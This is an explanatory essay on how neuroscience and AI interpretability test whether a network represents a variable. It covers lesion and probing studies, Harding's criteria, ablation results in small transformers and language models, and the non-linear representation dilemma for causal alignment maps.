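Neuroscientists seldom know the right answer in advance, so they can't easily check whether their methods would find it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. It was the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's early games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors were connected, and used this to build a simulation accurate enough to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The simulation was too slow to play the games, so Jonas and Kording studied the simulated chip as each game started up.

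A processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that switch on the right parts of the chip, carries it out and stores the result. An instruction might be to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip. The adder is made of smaller adders for single binary digits, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording would have considered the methods successful if they had led towards this description.

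"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes a lesion experiment that removed one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game when removed. A neuroscientist who reasoned about these results as if they came from brain lesions might conclude that a transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* was specialized for that game.

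The causal claim would be true, since *Donkey Kong* does not start without that transistor, but the name would be misleading. No transistor on the chip is specific to a game. Each is part of a simple component, such as an adder, that one game may need during start-up when the others don't, so the result is unlikely to predict which transistors a fourth game would need.

The methods that looked for variables did little better. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors during *Space Invaders* to six signals, then compared these with 25 signals that engineers know to be important. Some matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. The chip does use these variables, but finding them revealed little about how it processes information. In a separate analysis, some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of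 the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five examples they present directly helped set it. The correlation probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

The complete wiring diagram was not enough either. An algorithm sorted the transistors by their connections into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. The diagram made the simulation possible, but it did not show which groups of transistors formed registers and adders. This is evidence against the view that tracing connections makes the study of representations unnecessary.

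Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study counts less against circuit analysis as researchers now practise it. Each lesion tested whether a whole game would still boot, and a game requires many different operations. Jonas and Kording think that lesions might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. Wang and colleagues came closer to this in GPT-2 small by studying one narrow task with sentences that differed in a single respect.

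A similar experiment on the chip might start with a run in which the chip adds 3 in register A to 4 in register B. The experimenter replaces the contents of register A with its contents from another run, when it held 5. If the chip is adding the two registers, the result should be 9. But to design that test and interpret its result, the experimenter has to know that certain transistors store a number in binary. Jonas and Kording similarly suggest that someone who controlled the inputs and understood binary encoding well might find an adder by searching for it.

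### How animals keep track of their heading

Research on the sense of direction went much better. In the 1980s, James Ranck discovered neurons in rats that fire strongly when the animal's head points in a particular direction. This direction varies from cell to cell, so the cells' combined activity indicates which way the animal is facing. This activity continues in the dark and changes as the animal turns. The recordings showed what the cells encode, but not how the brain stores a heading without seeing anything or updates it during a turn.

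In the 1990s, theorists proposed a network called a ring attractor. Its neurons can be pictured in a circle, each next to those that prefer similar directions. *Coordination through Inhibition* (2021) describes the connections that such a network needs. Neurons that are close together excite one another, which keeps a patch of activity going after its input stops. Inhibition across the whole ring prevents the patch from spreading, leaving a single "bump" of activity whose position represents the animal's heading. When the animal turns, two further sets of connections push the bump clockwise or anticlockwise.

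The theory depended on the earlier discovery of the cells. The ring is an ordering of a rat's heading cells by preferred direction, not a physical circle. The claim that neighbours excite one another is about wiring, but nobody could state or test it without knowing what each cell encodes.

The wiring was hard to test in mammals, whose heading cells lie in areas containing millions of neurons. According to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, researchers still had not managed to measure the pattern of connections between these cells. In the fruit fly, however, the ring is visible under a microscope as the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped part of the brain made up of 16 wedges. Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) held a walking fly in place, surrounded it with a virtual scene and recorded calcium levels in the ellipsoid body, which rise when neurons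 are active. They saw one bump of activity that moved around the ring as the fly turned. The bump moves in the opposite direction to the body, as *Coupled symmetric and asymmetric circuits underlying spatial orientation in fruit flies* explains, much as a compass needle seems to swing anticlockwise to someone turning clockwise.

Kakaria and de Bivort (2017), in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*, list five signs of a ring attractor in these recordings. The bump followed an external object and persisted after the object had gone. With two competing objects, it settled on one and only occasionally switched to the other. When an object moved, the bump slid or jumped to a new position. Its width was also similar whether the fly saw a single bar (about 82 degrees) or a whole panorama (about 85 degrees), as one would expect if the ring's own connections set the width. *A computational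 model of the integration of landmarks and motion* reproduced both figures, but its designers had chosen the strength of the excitation to match the measured width, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

Recordings alone could not rule out that another part of the brain stored the heading and the ring merely reflected it. Kim and others (2017) therefore used light to activate neurons at a different place on the ring. An artificial bump replaced the original, and the circuit maintained the new one. This resembles activation patching, since the experimenters wrote a new value into the representation and observed what the network did with it. However, they were testing how the ring keeps its estimate, not whether the fly uses that estimate to steer.

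*Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* identifies a second population of neurons, which carries the fly's turning speed and pushes the bump around the ring through a loop of connections with the compass neurons. Hulse and others (2021) then analysed a map of the region's connections, which their colleagues had reconstructed from electron-microscope images. The fly's network had the wiring of a ring attractor as well as its activity, with details that the general theory had left open. For example, the ring modelled in *A unified mechanism for innate and learned visual landmark guidance* needs three types of excitatory neuron and one inhibitory type, through which the compass neurons inhibit one another.

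This is a good example of researchers first finding a variable and then the circuit that maintains it. After the heading cells were discovered, theorists had to work out what kind of network could produce their activity before experimenters knew which connections to look for. The later experiments also strengthened the original claim about encoding, because they gave researchers reason to think that the ring maintains the heading and does not just correlate with it. Heading was an unusually convenient variable because it is a single circular quantity and researchers already had a good idea of how an animal might use it.

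### Where artificial networks differ

A researcher studying GPT-2 small can record every activation exactly, change any of them and run the same sentence again. This removes some of the difficulties of brain scanning. A voxel's value depends on blood flow and combines the activity of many neurons, so a classifier may use differences that no neuron receives as a signal. A probe on the residual stream receives the same numbers that the network's next layer receives. But the probe can still combine them in a way that no later layer does, so the objection about greedy classifiers also applies to artificial networks. Jonas and Kording also had complete access to their simulated chip, but that access was not enough to identify which variables to look for.

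Researchers can control an artificial network's activity exactly, so they also have less need for indirect evidence that the network uses the information they decode. Neuroscientists compare correct and incorrect trials partly because they can't replace one precise pattern of activity in a person's brain with another. In an artificial network, researchers can make that replacement and see whether the answer changes. Reaction times have no direct equivalent in GPT-2 small, which performs the same number of steps for every word it predicts.

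Ablations in a neural network are easier to interpret than brain lesions in one respect. A damaged brain can reorganise itself over time, so a patient's later behaviour may not reveal what the missing area used to do. GPT-2 small's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so when its backup heads immediately take over from the missing Name Movers, the ability to compensate must already have been in the weights.

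The fly's compass neurons are easier to interpret than a language model's activations because they are arranged in order of the headings they represent. Once Seelig and Jayaraman could see the neurons' activity, they could almost read the fly's heading from where the activity was. The order of the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream has no such meaning, so a researcher looking for the position of a repeated name has to find the directions that encode it.

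## Does decoding a variable show that the network represents it?

Suppose a probe can read the position of the repeated name from a direction in GPT-2 small's activations. Whether the network represents that position depends on what "represent" means. People in machine learning often call any activation between input and output a representation, and in that sense the answer is trivially yes. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly, for an internal state that helps to explain the system's behaviour by standing in for something else.

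A probe can succeed without finding such a state. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) discuss Othello-GPT, a language model that other researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. A probe on its activations could tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The model may keep track of the board, or its activations might contain only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules in its own training and worked out the board from the moves. Or the model might track the board in one part of its activations while the probe reads another part that the model ignores. To rule out these last two possibilities, a researcher can edit the activations so that the probe reads a black square as white, and check whether the model's next moves change accordingly.

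### What representation requires

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property of the input:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

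A probe that succeeds on new data satisfies the information criterion. To test whether the network uses the information, Harding would remove it, leave the rest of the activations unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If the activations represent whether the subject is singular or plural, removing that information should bring the two words close to 50% each. If the model instead switched to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, its output might be worse, but it would still be distinguishing singular from plural.

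Misrepresentation is meant to explain errors. Harding imagines that BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that it has classed "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher could change the activations until probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving everything else unchanged. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the suspicion was right. Geiger, Harding and Icard apply the same criteria to the puzzle about two pairs of objects. They find it natural to say that a network misrepresents two different objects when it treats them as the same, and perhaps that this helps to explain its wrong answer.

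Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps criteria similar to the first two and drops the third. For him, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, this lets the system behave robustly in ways related to the feature, and the state has a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He argues that accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. A driver who always holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who uses only the highways will do fine with a map that gets everything except the highways wrong. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also treats Harding's third criterion as redundant for its purposes.

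The Toronto examples show that a wrong representation needn't lead to a wrong answer. This is a problem for Harding's test but less of one for her criterion, because the side streets on the second map are wrong even if no one drives down them. *Use and usability* (2026) explains why the possibility of error might matter. If we know only that a response correlates with certain objects, we can't call any instance of it a mistake. To say that a response to a face-like object misrepresents it as a face, we must assume that the system's task is to detect faces, or that later stages read the response in a particular way.

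Yetman also objects that Harding ties each representation to one task. A person's map of Toronto helps explain how she gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how she gets between any other two points in the city. Harding's version is easier to test, because an experiment always involves a particular task. But if Yetman is right, a network may still represent a variable that makes no difference to one task.

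They agree that a state represents something only if it carries information about it and also has a causal role, so a probe alone can't show that a network represents anything.

### Removing what the probe has found

In 2021 Yanai Elazar and others introduced an early test of use called amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found and measures how much worse the network performs. If a linear probe reads the direction *u*, a list of numbers scaled to length 1, one can delete that direction from the activations *h* by computing

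h′ = h − (u · h) u.

This sets the component along *u* to zero and leaves the components at right angles to it unchanged. But a second probe may find the same information along another direction, so the experimenter trains a new probe on *h′*, deletes its direction too, and repeats until linear probes can no longer recover the information. The network then continues from what is left. For comparison, Elazar and others also deleted an equal number of random directions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) notes their finding that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the task depends on the information.

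Harding points out that this kind of deletion can mislead in two ways. It removes only what linear probes can read, and nonlinear probes have recovered properties afterwards. The network's later layers might recover them too, so performance might not fall even if the network uses the property. Deletion can also remove too much. If the directions that carry the part of speech of "waltzes" overlap with those that carry the part of speech of "danced", deleting one damages the other, and that damage may be what lowers performance. Harding recommends training probes for the other properties too and checking that their predictions stay roughly the same after the deletion.

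### Matching brackets

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) chose a task in which the true value of every relevant variable is easy to calculate. They trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). Each closing bracket must match the most recently opened bracket that is still open. The depth is the number of brackets still open. In ([{}]), the depth after each symbol is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the basic version of the task, with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10, the networks chose the right closing bracket at least 98.2% of the time when the matching opening bracket was ten or more positions back.

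The researchers trained probes for the depth, the distance between two brackets in the tree formed by the nesting, and the type of the last open bracket. The probe for the last open bracket was always right. The depth probe's predictions correlated with the true depth at 0.67. For distance the correlation was only 0.35, and the predictions had a larger overall error than always guessing the average. The paper calls all three variables decodable, which overstates the result for distance.

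At a closing bracket, the attention head in the second layer directs about 98% of its attention to the matching opening bracket. When Sharma and colleagues blocked this connection in harder versions of the task, accuracy fell by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blocking a random connection lowered it by 0.014. Deleting the depth direction from the residual stream had no effect on accuracy in those versions. In the basic version, deleting the eight main directions used by the distance probe lowered accuracy by 0.015, while deleting eight random directions lowered it by 0.485. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the networks depend much more on attention to the matching bracket than on the directions the probes use.

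A result in their appendix complicates this conclusion. A head computes its queries and keys, which determine where it attends, from the residual stream. When the researchers removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys instead, the share of attention on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 with eight directions and by 0.89 with 32. Those directions probably help the head find the matching bracket, but the appendix doesn't include a comparison with removing random directions, so some of the fall may be general damage.

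Timing could explain the difference. The probes were trained on activations from the final layer, which comes after the attention head, so deleting a direction there can't change where the head attended. An ablation with no effect therefore shows only that the network didn't need that direction at that point, not that it never used the variable.

Deleting the direction that the probe used for the last open bracket also had much less effect than blocking the connection. But no network can choose the right closing bracket without information about which bracket is open, so the deletion must have left enough of that information in place. So we can't infer that the network doesn't use depth just because the same kind of deletion has little effect for depth.

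The main comparison is also between two different kinds of intervention. Blocking a connection stops everything the opening bracket's activations would have passed on, while deleting a direction removes only one component of the activations. We would expect blocking the connection to do more damage even if the network used both the connection and the direction.

Sharma and colleagues repeated the experiment with simple English sentences, in which a network had to match a verb to its subject despite other nouns in between. In three of four trained networks, blocking the connection from subject to verb in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also sent information about the subject through the first layer, and failed only when the researchers blocked both routes. A researcher who had tested only the second layer of the fourth network might have concluded that the connection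 was unimportant.

### Counting objects

In the bracket experiments, probes found variables whose removal made little difference. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both this mismatch and the reverse in a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. The network takes its answer from an extra token, the CLS token, which gathers information from the patches. They trained the network to count between 1 and 10 black squares and rectangles on an empty background, until it made no mistakes.

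In a typical experiment, one image contains objects A and B, and a second contains only A. Huang and Chang copied the activations for A from the first image's run into the second's. Doing this in the early layers did not change the network's answer, but doing it in the middle layers changed the answer from 1 to 2. Copying in the other direction changed it from 2 to 1. So by the middle layers, the activations for A depend on what else is in the image, and the later layers respond to the difference.

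Linear probes for the total count were not accurate on the object tokens in these middle layers. Their accuracy exceeded 90% in the final layers, but by then copying the object tokens no longer affected the answer. Probes on the CLS token exceeded 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

The architecture explains part of this. An object token can affect the answer only if a later layer copies information from it to the CLS token. Few layers remain near the end of the network, so an accurate count in an object token there may never reach the CLS token. For the CLS token, Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding information in the middle layers, which could override the effect of an early replacement. They describe both explanations as preliminary.

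The middle-layer object tokens are harder to explain. They affect the answer but may not contain the exact count. In an image of three objects, Huang and Chang removed two, then replaced the remaining object's middle-layer activations with those from the original run. The answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. With four objects, restoring the activations of three of them never brought the answer back to 4. Each token may therefore carry only a rough or partial signal, such as "there is something else in the image", and a probe trained to choose among ten exact counts would then do poorly. The probes may also have needed more data, since the whole dataset contained 1,000 images and each token has 768 numbers. A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe, with this much training, could not decode this choice of variable.

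### Which parts of a truth probe affect behaviour?

Tiwari and colleagues tested an existing truth probe on a larger model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The prompts contained factual statements and instructed the model to judge them incorrectly. They applied the probe to the activations at layer 20, just before the model answered "True" or "False". Given one true statement and one false one, the probe scored the true one higher 98% of the time.

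The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. If feature *i* is active with strength *f_i* along direction *d_i*, and the probe's weights are *w*, the probe's reading is approximately

w · h ≈ Σ f_i (w · d_i).

A feature's contribution therefore depends on both its alignment with the probe and its activation strength. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 5 contributes 1.5.

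When Tiwari and colleagues removed the 16 best-aligned features, the model changed its answer on 6.1% of statements. Removing the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's reading, counting both alignment and strength, changed 17.6% of answers. Removing 16 random features changed 0.8%, and deleting the probe's whole direction changed 18.1%.

The paper's title suggests a sharper contrast than the experiment supports. Both sets of features came from the probe, and deleting the probe's direction had the largest effect, so the probe did find something that affects behaviour. But the features most closely aligned with a probe are not necessarily the ones responsible for that effect. This matters because researchers commonly interpret a probe by looking at the features or neurons it weights most heavily.

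### Four possible outcomes

A researcher who probes some activations and then intervenes on them can get four combinations of results. The counting network produced all four.

| Result | Example from the counting network | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable, and changing it affects the answer | CLS token in the final layers | The network probably uses the variable here, if the answer changes as predicted |
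| Decodable, but changing it has no effect | Object tokens in the final layers | The information is present, but this experiment found no use for it |
| Hard to decode, but changing it affects the answer | Object tokens in the middle layers | Something here matters, but perhaps not the variable the probe looked for |
| Hard to decode, and changing it has no effect | CLS token in the early layers | Nothing yet suggests that the network represents the variable here |

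Each of these results applies only to part of the network. A linear probe can't read the count from the early CLS token, but the information needed to work it out is spread across the image patches all along.

People most often misinterpret the second combination. If a variable is decodable but deleting it has no effect, it may be a by-product that the network ignores. The network may also have a second copy, have already used the information, or store it along directions that the experimenter didn't delete. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, give an example of the last possibility. In models trained on both text and images, they calculated the direction that separates a model's average activations for text from those for images. Deleting this direction in Chameleon-7B lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage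 points on a navigation puzzle written entirely in words and raised accuracy on logic puzzles by 5.6 points.

In the larger Chameleon-30B, the researchers tried the same kind of direction with 19 combinations of layers and strengths and found no effect. These attempts failed because the direction was wrong. When the researchers recalculated it by running real images through the model, deleting the new direction harmed navigation 33.2 points more than logic.

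In another model, BAGEL, they found no suitable direction in the part that handles image understanding. A probe that used the difference between text and images along a single direction was 73% accurate, but deleting that direction had no selective effect on spatial puzzles. Deleting 16 directions lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on the spatial puzzles, but by 32.3 points on the logic puzzles. The spatial information may be mixed with information the model needs for everything. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues say of a similar model, a failed one-direction ablation doesn't show whether the information is absent or spread over many directions.

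### Why intervention alone can mislead

Relying on interventions instead of probes doesn't avoid these problems, because an intervention shows that some activations matter, not what information they carry. Deleting eight random directions from the bracket network reduced its accuracy by nearly half, but that is no reason to think those directions represent a variable. Some of the damage from any deletion may come from giving the later layers activations unlike those they normally receive.

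An intervention can also change a related variable by accident. In the truth experiment, Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features that were aligned with the probe and that a separate calculation had identified as likely to affect the answer. On a sample of 800 statements, this changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The researchers take this consistency as a sign of real causal control. But the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, and those answers could change only to "False". This makes it hard to tell whether the features encoded the truth of the statement or a general tendency to answer "True".

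In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked language models yes-or-no questions about imaginary worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. In each of eight models, a linear probe could read the answer supported by the prompt at least 96.9% of the time, but the model's own answers were right at most 52.5% of the time. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, they then found a direction that distinguished pairs of questions with the cause and effect swapped. Deleting this direction removed 96% of the difference between the model's next-word predictions for the two questions in a pair.

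Pushing the activations along the direction didn't reliably change the model's answer, even though the previous result seems to show that the model uses the direction to represent the answer. A different method, designed to erase all linear information about the answer, removed only 22% of the difference between the paired predictions. The direction therefore probably carries information besides the answer, perhaps including which of the two things the question names as the cause. Replacing the model's entire activations at that layer with those from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of its wrong answers, but this changes many variables at once.

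Activation patching avoids some of this by copying activations from a run that differs in one respect. But Harding notes that if we copy activations from a sentence with a plural subject, we still assume that the network represented that subject as plural. A plural subject doesn't guarantee this, and the assumption is least safe when the network makes the errors that misrepresentation is supposed to explain.

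The design of the experiment also guarantees some patching results. Sharma and colleagues restored a corrupted bracket network's activations at the closing bracket, just after the second layer's attention. This always recovered the right answer, as they acknowledge it had to, because everything the network computes after that point depends only on the restored activations. The informative result was that restoring them just before the attention step had no effect, so the missing information comes from that step. A probe can then help identify that information. When they changed the type of an opening bracket, the probe for the last open bracket followed the change perfectly, while the depth probe's accuracy stayed the same.

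### What would settle the question?

No single experiment can prove that a network represents a variable, because one can't check every other property that an intervention might have changed. Harding therefore treats the evidence as a matter of degree. The case is strong if a probe can read the variable on inputs where it doesn't coincide with its usual correlates, and if setting it to a new value changes the output in the way that value predicts. After the intervention, probes for other properties should give the same readings as before, and equally large changes in random directions should not have the same effect. Harding's misrepresentation test would add evidence from the network's errors. When the network is wrong and the probe reads the wrong value, correcting the value should correct the answer.

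Showing that a network doesn't use a variable is harder. The experimenter would have to remove the information everywhere that later layers could read it, confirm that new probes, including nonlinear ones, can no longer decode it, and show that the network performs just as well on a task for which the variable matters.

The bracket experiment didn't meet that last condition for depth. To choose the right type of closing bracket, a network needs only the type of the last bracket still open, so it could get a perfect score without using depth. But depth matters for other predictions about the same strings. At the maximum depth the next symbol must be a closing bracket, and a string can end only when the depth is zero. If removing the information about depth made a network open an eleventh nested bracket, or end a string with brackets still open, that would be good evidence that the network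 represents depth.

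## Can an algorithm be identified without assuming how variables are encoded?

An interchange intervention needs an alignment map, a function that specifies which part of the activations stands for which variable. Distributed alignment search looks for this map among rotations, so it finds only variables that occupy directions or linear subspaces of the activations. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function, and a network might well store some variables in a form that no rotation can isolate. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map, almost any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for the task it performs, so the test can't be used to identify which algorithm the network implements.

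### The theorem

The proof makes five assumptions:

- One could list all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This is true of text and of digital images.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that produces it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
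- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random starting weights almost surely satisfy the second, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in principle, because some language models may be unable to produce every word in their vocabulary, but it seems to hold in practice.

The proof builds a map that itself performs the algorithm's computation. It first chooses new coordinates for the activations so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole input. There are enough real numbers to do this because the inputs are countable. Any variable in the algorithm can then be computed from any coordinate. For example, to find out whether the first-listed person is the giver, the map can identify the sentence from one coordinate and check it.

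Now suppose we swap one coordinate, so that the activations contain the source's serial number in one place and the base's everywhere else. No real sentence produces this mixture, so we can choose how the map translates it back into activations. The mixture identifies both sentences, which lets us calculate what the algorithm would answer after the swap and choose activations that make the network give that answer. Enough activations produce each answer for every mixture to have its own, which keeps the map reversible.

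The network passes every test only because the map was built to contain the right answers. Translating the mixtures differently would make it pass the tests for a rival algorithm too. A rotation can't be built this way, because its effect on a few independent sets of activations determines its effect on all the others.

### What the maps did in practice

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested three kinds of map. With the identity map, they left the neurons as they are and searched for the best group of them. The linear map is in effect a rotation, as in distributed alignment search. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network, and adding layers can make it more powerful.

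They began with hierarchical equality, the puzzle about two pairs of objects, using networks with three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, they found the same pattern as earlier researchers: the algorithm that makes both comparisons fitted the early layers well and the third layer badly. With non-linear maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fit no longer indicated where the network kept its comparisons. The most powerful maps also reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

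A further experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers knew. The task involves three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the first and second pairs both match or the second and third both do. Two different algorithms always give the correct answer. One checks each of those two conditions and returns "true" if either holds. The other checks whether the second pair matches and whether at least one of the other pairs does, and returns "true" only if both hold.

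The researchers trained one network to follow the first algorithm and another to follow the second, with both storing their intermediate results in the second layer. With identity and linear maps, the algorithm each network was trained to follow scored perfectly in that layer, while the other scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both networks, so these scores could not be used to identify which algorithm a network had been trained to follow.

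The researchers then tested language models on the indirect object task, which uses sentences like the one about the mango. They used Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many stages of training, in four sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person listed. Only the two larger models learn the task. Yet with non-linear maps, the algorithm aligned perfectly with all four models before any training. It also aligned with the trained 31-million and 70-million models, which cannot do the task, though less accurately than with their untrained versions. They suggest that late in training, the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

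A model that fails a task can still match an algorithm that solves it. When the base and source are the same sentence, the map and its inverse cancel out, and the untrained model gets the answer wrong as usual. It gives the algorithm's answers only when the swap has put something new into its activations. A high score for a model that can't do the task is therefore a sign that the map has learned the task.

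The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, when the model's weights were random. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues say this makes them lean towards linear encoding, but they say they can't turn the intuition into an argument. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it too may have learned some of the task.

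### How hard are the maps to learn?

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the same research quite differently, saying that its experimenters found it "strikingly difficult" to identify the right interventions and that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them. Their account is hard to reconcile with the perfect scores on untrained language models, but it fits one of the experiments.

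In that experiment, the algorithm for hierarchical equality that stores only the first object's identity stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. To find out why, Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on 1.28 million examples, and it scored no more than 55% even on those. When they trained it on only 1,000, it scored over 99% on them. So the theorem probably does apply, but the map was too small to learn so many arbitrary cases.

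The trained network made this especially difficult. It gave no two of the 1.28 million inputs the same activations, but it nearly erased differences that didn't affect the comparisons. Among the raw inputs, the closest pairs whose comparisons differed were about twice as far apart as the closest pairs whose comparisons agreed. By the first layer, they were about 20 times as far apart. A map for the first-object algorithm has to recover the exact object from those tiny differences, whereas the map for the mango sentence needs only a yes-or-no variable.

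The difficulty of learning a map therefore gives some protection against false alignments, but only for some algorithms. Maps for the language models were also sometimes hard to learn. With the smallest untrained model, the map's error didn't improve for about 2,000 training steps, then suddenly fell. For one of five retrained versions of the 410-million-parameter model, the researchers found no good map.

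### The dispute about probes again

Researchers had the same argument about probes several years earlier. Pimentel and colleagues showed that if probes can be arbitrarily complex, every layer encodes everything in the sentence. This parallels the 2025 result that if maps can be arbitrarily complex, a network implements every algorithm for its task. Tiago Pimentel also supervised the 2025 work, and both proofs assume that different inputs never produce the same activations.

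As Sutter and colleagues point out, researchers never settled that dispute. They could apply the same remedies to alignment maps, such as control tasks and penalties for complexity, and one group has used control tasks that way. But no remedy establishes how complex a map can be before it stops describing the network.

To intervene on a variable, we must first decide which functions of the activations could count as storing it. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network uses, but if we allow any map, we can find whatever we look for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. It is the strongest argument that claims about algorithms depend on how variables are encoded, which is what probing studies.

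Some circuit results avoid this dilemma. Researchers can show that GPT-2 small's answer depends on certain heads simply by removing them. Wang and colleagues didn't need a map to find the position signal either, because they replaced the heads' whole outputs, though they did have to assume that heads were suitable units. The dilemma arises when someone claims that one part of those outputs is the position variable and other parts are not.

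### Does a wall run a word processor?

Philosophers had already encountered a version of this problem. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of computer program. John Searle suggested in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern in its molecules' movements would match the program's structure. The trick is to list the states the object passes through and pair them with the states of the program.

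The usual answer was to put stricter conditions on the pairing. David Chalmers required that the parts of the program correspond to parts of the object, and that the object would also have behaved correctly in circumstances that never arose. A list of the wall's actual states doesn't show what the wall would have done if someone had pressed a different key. Geiger, Harding and Icard observe that the new theorem is a stronger triviality argument because it holds even under this requirement. The contrived map gives the right result for every hypothetical swap it covers.

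They accept the conclusion because their notion of implementation is minimal. If we only want to control one network on a fixed set of inputs, they argue, the contrived map is enough. They even suggest reading the proof as a recipe for controlling the network in terms of any algorithm we like.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also require a good explanation to generalise to new inputs and preferably to what the network does after further training. They expect this to rule out maps that are unrelated to how the network works. They think the right restriction on maps may differ between brains and artificial networks, and from one task to another.

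One of the Pythia experiments supports them. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names absent from the maps' training data, the alignment with the untrained 410-million-parameter model failed. With the trained model, the non-linear map remained perfect and the linear map did reasonably well, so generalisation distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't.

It is less clear whether generalisation can distinguish between two algorithms for a network that has learned the task. In the experiment with three pairs of objects, both algorithms still scored almost perfectly when the non-linear maps were tested on new inputs. These inputs were of the same kind as before, so a harder test might have separated the two. Until someone runs one, we would learn almost nothing about GPT-2 small from the claim that it implements the three-step procedure under the minimal notion,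 because the same would be true of any large enough network that solves the task.

### Is encoding linear?

If the linear representation hypothesis is true, and networks encode their variables linearly, there is a good reason to use only linear maps. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which networks represent all their features as linear directions, from a weak form, in which they represent some that way. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. The weak form has plenty of support, but it can't justify using only linear maps for a variable that nobody has examined, since that variable might be one of the exceptions.

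There are theoretical reasons to expect networks to encode many features linearly, as directions in activation space. Networks compute largely by adding up weighted inputs, which makes features encoded this way easy to use. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that language models repeatedly rescale their activations, which may favour storing information in a vector's direction instead of its length. Linear probes have found directions for sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal, and pushing activations along such directions reliably changes behaviour. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites similar results for places and dates.

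Even so, the paper on steering vectors calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. In the best-known counterexample, models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. They also appear to store numbers along a helix. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that refusal and truthfulness take up several dimensions.

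These findings refute the idea that each feature has a single direction, but they're less of a problem for linear alignment maps, because a circle lies in a plane. A rotation can isolate that plane, and an experimenter can then swap everything encoded in it. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn have argued that the linear representation hypothesis has only ever been about whether features add and scale linearly, not how many dimensions they have.

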